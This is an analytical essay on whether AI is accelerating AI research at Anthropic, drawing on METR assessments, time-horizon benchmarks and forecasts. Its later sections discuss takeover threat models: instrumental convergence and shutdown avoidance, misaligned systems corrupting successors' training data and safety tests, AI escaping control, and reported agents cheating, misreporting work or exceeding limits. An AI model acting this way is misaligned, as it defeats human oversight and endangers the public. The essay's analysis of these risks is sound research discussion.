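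These figures would mean that Anthropic's engineers were more than five times as productive in the third quarter as in the second only if the amount of code measured progress. More likely, people now produce code that was not worth writing before, such as extra tests or a tool that someone needs for one afternoon, because producing it takes almost no effort. Some of the code is also poor. METR's *Notes* includes a research update from March 2026 which found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents had written and that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

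Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless infers from the eightfold figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code still needed as much planning and analysis as before, then even instant coding would only double their output of code, because the other work would fill their day. An eightfold rise therefore means either that much of the new code has little value or that quickly written code can replace some of the thinking, for example when a researcher tests five versions of an idea instead of working out in advance which is best.

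### Surveys and a trial that stopped working

The best way to measure AI's effect on productivity is to randomize its use. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who did some tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI, yet afterwards the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and repeating the trial has proved difficult. In August 2025 METR began a new experiment with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the data. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Others withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take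 twenty hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The missing developers and tasks probably make AI look less useful than it is. The developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence that it now helps them, but it doesn't show how much.

Survey estimates of the gain range from METR's 1.4 to 2 times for technical workers to fourfold at Anthropic. METR doubts that the gain is as large as even its own 349 respondents said. Surveys can also be falsely reassuring. In February 2026, Anthropic used one to support its claim that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

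Even an honest and accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up work depends on which gain it measures. METR distinguishes the gain on tasks people did before AI, on tasks they do now, and in the total value of their work. Suppose a chart used to take an engineer a full working day, but AI makes one in six minutes, and the engineer now makes ten a day. AI is about 80 times as fast at that task, but the extra charts add little value if the engineer previously thought charts worth making only once a month.

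### How much research AI leads

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This estimate is more relevant than a count of code to whether AI is speeding up AI research, because leading a piece of work involves deciding what to do next. The share rose much faster than hiring could explain.

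However, Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate, and Claude did the work under human supervision. A model may define leading too loosely, and outsiders cannot compare its ratings with those of independent researchers. The share also does not measure the value of the work. If people lead 100 projects and Claude adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude leads 26% of the projects without replacing any human research.

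*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, reports a forecast by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting. Todd extrapolated the trend to Claude leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and to nearly full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining three-quarters of the work is like the first quarter. Companies hand over the easiest work first, so the rest may take longer.

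### Time horizons

Tests avoid some of these problems, because the examiner knows what the AI was asked to do and whether it succeeded. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. To calculate it, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI model, and works out the task length, in human working time, at which the model's success rate is 50%.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

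A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, so it cannot simply take over from an employee for 27 hours. If nobody corrected its mistakes, it would complete a project of ten such tasks in a row about once in a thousand attempts. The tasks are also mostly about software, so a long horizon is not evidence of general intelligence. A system could have a month-long horizon on these tasks and still be bad at judging which month-long project is worth doing.

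The choice of tasks also matters. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the older set of 170 tasks. Of these, 66 took a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks that took from about a minute to 30 hours, and only seven were complex AI research tasks that took eight hours or more. The November update added much longer tasks and some that are harder to score.

Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on such tasks, but from a lower level.

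A steadily doubling horizon is evidence of rapid progress, but not by itself of an explosion. If AI were speeding up its own development more and more, the doubling time should keep getting shorter.

### Shadow evaluations

Tests with a fixed score leave out the part of research where someone has to decide what would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" to test that part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the agent's papers. The agent could not look up the findings because they were not yet online, and the graders had already spent months on the same question.

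The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for AI models, further credit for chips, and internet access. They did all the engineering without help. But the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

The agents' records show how they failed. They proposed research directions much like those of the human authors, then rejected them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the objections that the human graders later made were already in these reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded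 the conference's length limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all of these failures recurred.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. More importantly, the experiment didn't test a human researcher new to the question, who might also have failed in six days. Stronger models have come out since. Still, the experiment is direct evidence against the idea that a company could hand a whole research project to an AI in the summer of 2026 and expect a good result. It is weaker evidence about AI's effect on the pace of research, because an agent that does all the engineering saves a lot of time for a person who supplies the judgement.

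AI-written papers have done better in ordinary peer review. One of three papers by the system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

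### The proofs of autumn 2026

The evidence from mathematics looks very different. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In the same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams (2026) published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it.

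The best human specialists had tried and failed to settle these questions, so AI is superhuman at some work that needs original ideas. We can no longer argue that it only recombines what people have already done. Anyone who believes that AI research needs an ability that machines lack has to explain why these proofs didn't need it.

But people had already stated the problems precisely, and a proof can be checked line by line, in the case of the Unique Games Conjecture by a computer. A model can therefore fail a thousand times and lose only the cost of running it, as long as one attempt succeeds. Some AI research also allows repeated attempts with a clear test of success. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents beat experts at tuning the training of small language models, where each attempt gets a score. But nobody can verify a laboratory's choice of research direction in advance.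 The laboratory has to run experiments that may need thousands of chips for weeks, and it could not afford a thousand failures.

A great theorem may also do little for software efficiency. One assumption that Alman and Vassilevska Williams refute is about finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The standard method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that saves roughly 1% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. The proofs greatly strengthen the case that AI will be able to do the checkable parts of AI research, but they are much weaker evidence that it will soon do the rest.

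### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The measures so far cover research inputs or AI performance on tests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead examines whether the company's models are improving faster, and how much of any acceleration is due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic's *An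 update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the arrangement "employee-like access", but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. The table shows Bot Mutiny's account of the results. The last column converts each figure into months of progress at the old pace.

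| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Progress in 12 months, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 times | 18–34 months |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1–2.9 times | 13–35 months |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The benchmarks behind the index are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models already get most answers right.

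It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. METR is confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. If the pace is really only 1.4 times the old one, the same 80% share means AI has added about a third of the old pace. METR also thinks other factors contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

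AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". This agrees with the shadow evaluations. AI seems to be speeding up people who still make the most important decisions.

The assessment's biggest weakness is that METR could not publish all its evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. The public must therefore trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80%.

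There are some reasons to trust the result. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so. The result also doesn't look like an outsider's exaggeration. Anthropic had told the public only that the factor was not yet 2, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the company's August risk report had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

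The public data is more ambiguous. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. Unreleased models make that view hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) replots METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. On that reading, progress has accelerated, but part of the apparent speedup was a one-time jump.

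### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger effect on researchers. She also reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has passed its own policy threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

If training compute and software each normally contribute half of the progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

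Cotra also assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that research effort grows with the square root of labour. To make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, AI then has to make researchers 4 to 9 times as productive. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, it takes ever more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates today's gain at about tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is very different from each having a team of ten.

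Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, an extrapolation she herself calls "naive" leads to superintelligence within a year, by about November 2027. The extrapolation depends on several conditions.

METR's estimate has to be roughly right, and AI has to be responsible for most of the acceleration. A pace 1.4 times the old one would be a much weaker start, because software progress may then need to be only 1.8 times as fast, which takes about a threefold labour gain under the same assumptions.

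The gains must also extend from well-specified tasks to the judgement that people still supply. If that judgement takes up a tenth of a researcher's work, AI can speed up the work at most tenfold until it takes over some of the judgement.

A shortage of chips could also limit how fast software progress becomes. Under Cotra's equal-shares assumption there is no such limit, because enough labour can always make up for the shortage. The table compares her assumption with a fairly severe bottleneck (a ρ of −0.5 in the economists' equation for research effort), under which software progress can never be more than four times as fast without more chips.

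| AI makes researchers | Software progress, Cotra's assumption | Software progress, severe bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times as productive | 3.5 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
| 100 times as productive | 10 times as fast | 3.3 times as fast |
| 1,000 times as productive | 32 times as fast | 3.8 times as fast |

The first row uses the gain that Anthropic's staff report, and nobody can measure software progress precisely enough to choose confidently between 2.4 and 3.5. If the severe bottleneck is real and software contributes half of all progress, total progress can reach only about 2.5 times its old pace, and Anthropic already has most of that gain. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a severe bottleneck, but the details behind the finding are redacted.

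Finally, the improvements have to continue until AI reaches superintelligence. Benchmark indexes don't define a score for that level, so even a correct forecast of the scores would not show when AI will far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Cotra's argument is a good reason to take a very short timeline seriously, but assigning that timeline a probability would require estimating how likely all these conditions are to hold together.

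### A one-off gain or the start of an explosion

AI progress can speed up even when AI is not accelerating the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer, a method that people invented. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests other explanations for a burst of progress at Anthropic. The company may have been catching up with its competitors, or it may have trained one unusually large model, which brings forward gains that it cannot repeat at the same rate.

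AI feedback can also double the pace of progress without causing an explosion. Suppose growth in staff and chips would by itself produce one unit of software progress a year, and each unit of progress makes AI useful enough to add another half unit. The total is then 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 2, so the pace doubles and stays there as long as staff and chips keep growing at the same rate. If each unit adds 0.6, the pace settles at 2.5 times the original, and if it adds 0.9, at ten times. The sum has no limit only if each unit adds at least one more, and then progress can keep accelerating even without growth in staff and chips. This threshold corresponds to a product of 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' test.

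Their estimate of a 9% gain in research effort per index point is 0.6 of the 15% they require. The resulting pace of 2.5 times is within the range Cotra infers for software. So METR's finding doesn't contradict the view that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, because such a loop can still make progress several times faster.

Telling these cases apart requires measuring whether the pace itself keeps rising. On dprkay's reading, Anthropic's index has recently risen about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year. The last row of the table assumes that the pace doubles again with every further 29 points, roughly as it did over the past year.

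| What happens after October 2026 | Rise in 6 months | Rise in 12 months | Pace after 12 months, compared with the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace falls back | 8 points | 15 points | the same |
| The pace stays where it is | 15 points | 29 points | 1.9 times |
| The acceleration compounds | 18 points | 49 points | 6.2 times |

After six months, steady progress and compounding progress differ by only about 3 points. dprkay's graph has gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between what seem to be versions of the same model, so a 3-point difference could easily be noise. After a year, the difference is about 20 points, which is much easier to detect if the index still works by then. Many benchmarks are already saturated, so METR would need harder tasks on the same scale.

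A rising pace would not by itself show that AI is driving it, because Anthropic could also have bought chips faster than before. The most informative measurement would be the growth of software efficiency at successive dates, alongside the growth of research staff, computing for experiments and AI's contribution to labour. If AI makes researchers 100 times as productive and software progress goes from about three times its old pace to ten times, the severe bottleneck hypothesis is wrong and Cotra's extrapolation becomes much more plausible. If software progress hardly changes, the doubling was most of what AI labour could achieve without more chips. METR has seen Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, the hardest of these figures for outsiders to obtain, but was not allowed to publish them.

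## Working out what dangers an explosion would bring

An intelligence explosion is a rise in the speed of AI progress, which is not harmful in itself. If Anthropic's acceleration compounds, it could lead to many medical cures or to a catastrophe, depending on what goals the new systems pursue, who controls them, and whether defences improve as fast as threats.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity has no premise about speed at all. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out in six steps:

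1. By 2070, it will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents, meaning ones with the goals people intended, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. They will end up disempowering all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

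An explosion would make step 3 more plausible, because developers would have less time to learn how to align each system. It would also make step 5 more plausible, because AI would be further ahead of people. But an explosion gives no reason to think that a misaligned agent would want power. The argument relies on two theses about the goals of intelligent machines to support that claim.

### Can a very intelligent machine have terrible goals?

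The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to be skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI that cared only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could be superhuman at all three. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it also allows for a benevolent superintelligence.

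Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that escapes human control must have general intelligence, which includes every important human ability. But the claim that an intelligent machine could have any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue whatever goal one already has. A machine with general intelligence could also reason about ethics, probably better than we can. It should therefore recognize that a goal such as turning everyone into paperclips is wrong, and choose a better one.

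Olle Häggström, who earlier defended the explosion hypothesis against charges of absurdity, answers that a machine could understand ethics perfectly and still keep its goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he imagines a paperclip maximizer that considers whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would normally produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if a stronger AI offered it 10^17 paperclips to do so, but it would be doing it for the paperclips, not because of any moral insight.

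Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, leaves some questions open, such as whether anyone who fully grasps those facts is moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. That seems enough to refute the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be good.

Unlike the paperclip maximizer, today's language models do not have one explicit goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. He adds that a mind without such values could not act intelligently in the real world, because it would not know which of countless possibilities were worth considering.

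This is a good reason to think that language models start much closer to human values than a mind picked at random. Bostrom expected the opposite in 2012, when he wrote that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones. But a model could know what people value without acting on it, as successful swindlers do. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Heylighen himself thinks the real difficulty is getting models to apply the ethical values they have learned. During an explosion, AI researchers might also move away from training models mainly on human text, either because they find a better method or because they do far more training on problems that a program can grade. Much later models may therefore not start as close to human values as today's do.

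### Do most goals lead to a search for power?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can give an agent such reasons. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to recount them, as long as recounting doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about.

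Bostrom's argument that an AI would have a reason to avoid shutdown doesn't depend on a drive to survive. An AI asked to fetch coffee has such a reason because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Heylighen correctly objects that language models lack a drive to survive, which evolution gave to living things because they die if they fail to maintain themselves, but this doesn't answer Bostrom's argument.

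Thorstad's objection is more serious. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: power would help agents with many different goals, such agents will pursue power, and they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. The first is easy to accept but does not imply the others. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion would require AI agents to care so little about such things that they would accept the loss of humanity's future to achieve their goals.

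Thorstad also tested a famous example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to find a quick cure for cancer gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence given that task. It rejected the plan and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it will do on a long task. In the summer of 2026, several organisations reported that AI agents had acted outside their assigned limits. Breaking a limit to finish a task is still very far from seeking control of humanity, so Thorstad is right to ask for a stronger argument.

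Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, for most possible goals, an agent does best to keep its options open. In a simplified version, an agent chooses its favourite of ten outcomes, one of which is shutting down. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 90% chance that it avoids shutdown.

Thorstad replies with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with 81 harmless states, such as counting different kinds of sheep, which the agent can never leave once it enters. By the same count, the agent now has a 90% chance of going to Dreamland. If that seems too easy a fix, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting is much the same, then the number of outcomes is not a good guide to what an agent will do.

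Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version. He measures power by the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how likely it can make each one. If one option gives everything another gives and more, agents with unknown goals will tend to choose it. But often neither option gives everything the other does, so we can't rank them. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to a quarter and leave the rest at one in twelve each.

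| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine of the ten outcomes are good) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (one of the ten outcomes is good) | 11% | 25% |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so predicting an agent's choice requires knowing something about its goals. This uncertainty largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power (the ability to make any outcome certain), because no other position could serve any goal better. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of AI that has a good chance of near-absolute power, and may be of little use for AI with strong rivals. Even an AI that could gain such power might be content with what it has or dislike seeking power.

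He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, so his result doesn't show that AI will try to take over, and Thorstad's gap remains. But it does identify the situation in which bad goals would matter most, and an explosion could produce that situation by putting one system far ahead of everything else.

### Society falls behind

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an explosion would add to the dangers of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity.

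The first danger is that AI capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass unemployment would arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare for them or to agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies. Ord adds that an explosion would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, careful decisions within companies and public understanding.

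Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. The table uses invented figures. Without AI, attackers take two years to design each virus, and they release it immediately. Defenders then need a year to design a vaccine and another year to make and deliver it.

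| What AI speeds up | Time between new viruses | Time to design and deliver a vaccine | Viruses without a vaccine at any one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 12 + 12 = 24 months | 1 |
| Design, tenfold | 2.4 months | 1.2 + 12 = 13.2 months | 5 or 6 |
| Design tenfold, delivery fourfold | 2.4 months | 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 months | about 2 |
| Design and delivery, tenfold | 2.4 months | 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 months | 1 |

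In the second row, defenders deal with each virus almost twice as fast as before, but they fall behind because new viruses arrive ten times as often and AI doesn't help with the slow part of the defenders' work.

The example assumes that only the difficulty of designing a virus holds attackers back. If very few people want to release a virus, and they would manage it only once a decade even with AI, faster vaccine design is pure gain. Some defences, such as better ventilation, also work against many viruses and can be in place before a new one appears. So AI favours the attacker in biology where many people would attack if they could and the defence has to reach everyone, but it does not always do so.

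Chan and colleagues expect a closer race in computer security, where AI can speed up both finding flaws and repairing them. Even there, a hospital may take weeks to install a repair that an AI system wrote in minutes. The order of discoveries also matters, because a model that can help design a virus might arrive before its developer knows how to stop people misusing it.

### People lose oversight of the research

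As AI takes over AI research, people have fewer chances to notice mistakes and gradually lose the expertise to recognise them. They could use other AI systems to watch for problems, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved challenge and say recent models have become harder to oversee.

A misaligned system that did the research could also affect every system after it. It might write some of the next model's training data, the training code and the tests used to judge whether that model is safe. Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all of its successors this way. Suppose each new system has a 1% chance of developing a bad goal that the tests miss, and that a system with such a goal always passes it on. After 50 generations, there is about a 40% chance that the latest system has one. At one generation a year, people would have decades to find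 the problem, but an explosion might go through 50 generations in a few years.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that nobody repairs the damage. A later system with good goals might be much better than people at finding a flaw in its predecessor. But a developer could rely on this only by keeping a trustworthy system outside the chain, since a corrupted model can't be trusted to inspect itself.

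Ord also worries that an explosion would make the jumps between released models larger. People have learned about the problems of AI partly by using models that were not yet very dangerous. Suppose a company releases a model every three months. If progress became ten times as fast, each new model would contain two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A model capable enough to reveal a new problem but too weak to do much harm might never be released. The company would have to release a model about every nine days to keep the jumps at their present size, which would leave hardly any time to study one before the next arrived.

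If a system did escape control, Chan and colleagues think it could spread to computers outside its developer's reach and form networks that are hard to contain. The worst result they mention is human extinction. For a system to cause harm this way, it must have bad goals, tests must miss them, and people must be unable to stop it afterwards. An explosion makes the last two more likely, but its effect on the system's goals is less certain.

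### Checks on power fail

The third danger is that an explosion could make one group too powerful for others to restrain, even if the AI is aligned. Courts, parliaments, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can think and act far more effectively than the rest. A state with a modest lead in military research might use an explosion to make that lead decisive, and rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack it first. Within a country, a few people with private access to the best AI could use it to persuade or manipulate important officials.

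Automation could also remove an old protection against tyranny. Anyone who wants to seize a government needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse. If AI does their work, a would-be dictator needs far fewer people to agree. Solving the alignment problem only in the narrow sense of making AI faithfully obey its owner would make this danger worse.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the view that everything depends on alignment. They list AI takeover, human takeover, new weapons, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. Some decisions about these issues would be hard to reverse, and a century's worth of them might arrive within a few years. A parliament could handle one badly just because it was still busy with the previous one.

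### Would one project pull far ahead?

How bad these dangers are depends partly on whether an explosion happens in one place or many. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Yudkowsky expected a sudden, local takeoff, in which a single AI improves itself so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. One of his reasons was that human brains differ fairly little from those of chimpanzees, but only humans have built a civilisation, so a small improvement in the design of a mind might have enormous effects. Hanson expected something more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary of the debate, describes Hanson's view that many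 people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and that each invention helps others to make the next, as gears led to steam engines and then to railways. In his view, no firm gets far ahead of the economy because it depends on other people's inventions.

So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with several large companies, with thousands of researchers and enormous numbers of chips, staying close to one another. But this is the period before full automation, and Ord argues that an explosion would turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader's progress becomes ten times as fast. Four months later, the gap would be more than three years of progress at today's pace, even if the rival were about to speed up in the same way. The gap would stay small only if rivals also got faster at copying the leader, which is hard when the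 leader keeps its best models to itself.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the picture of a single mind growing ever more intelligent. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Language let people build on what others had learned, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not grasp their effect on the whole economy. They think the next leap has already begun and will come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

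Part of their evidence comes from their study of reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. They found that the models' written reasoning contains something like a debate, with questions and corrections between different perspectives. When they strengthened this pattern, the models did better on hard problems. They conclude that people should put as much effort into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents. A courtroom, for example, works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Likewise, a government could use one AI system to audit another.

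This usefully corrects the image of a lone machine, but it doesn't show that power will be spread out. If a debate can happen inside one model, a whole society of agents can run in one company's data centres under one owner. Evans and colleagues describe how intelligence might be organised, while the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is also about who controls it. Institutions can check one another only if they start with some balance of power, and a large lead would remove that balance.

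If one project pulls far ahead, a misaligned system would have its best chance of gaining near-absolute power, and Tarsney's argument is strongest in this case. Safety would depend on a single company or government getting its system right and then not abusing it. But a project with a secure lead could stop for a few months to look for problems without being overtaken.

If many AI projects stay at a similar level, one actor is less likely to take control, and other systems could resist one that went wrong. Bostrom agrees that powerful rivals complicate the argument that an AI would seek unlimited resources. But more systems could go wrong, and more people could misuse them. Any company that paused for safety would fear losing its place, and states might fight over a lead they expected to become decisive.

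### What an explosion could do for us

An explosion could also bring great benefits years or decades early. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention much longer healthy lives, enough wealth for everyone to live better than today's billionaires, and better tools for cooperation and government. Any judgement of the risk should include these benefits, because delaying them would also lead to deaths. If a disease kills half a million people a year, a cure that arrives ten years early could save five million.

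Such a cure would still need trials and factories. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. These delays would hold back many of the benefits, but also new weapons that need rare materials or large factories. They would give less protection against dangers that need little physical work, such as cyberattacks and manipulation.

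AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would also give people time to respond. It might help make AI safer, too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems working on their own found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. A company with a thousand times as much research labour could put most of it into safety for a month before building anything more capable. Whether it did so would depend on its priorities and on how close its rivals were.

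How much AI could help with safety research depends on how much of that research people can check. A program can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but no simple test shows that a model has no hidden bad goals. If AI produced a thousand safety papers a day, people would have to rely on other AI systems to check them. AI is therefore most useful where people can verify its results, for example when it finds a specific flaw in a model and shows how to reproduce it.

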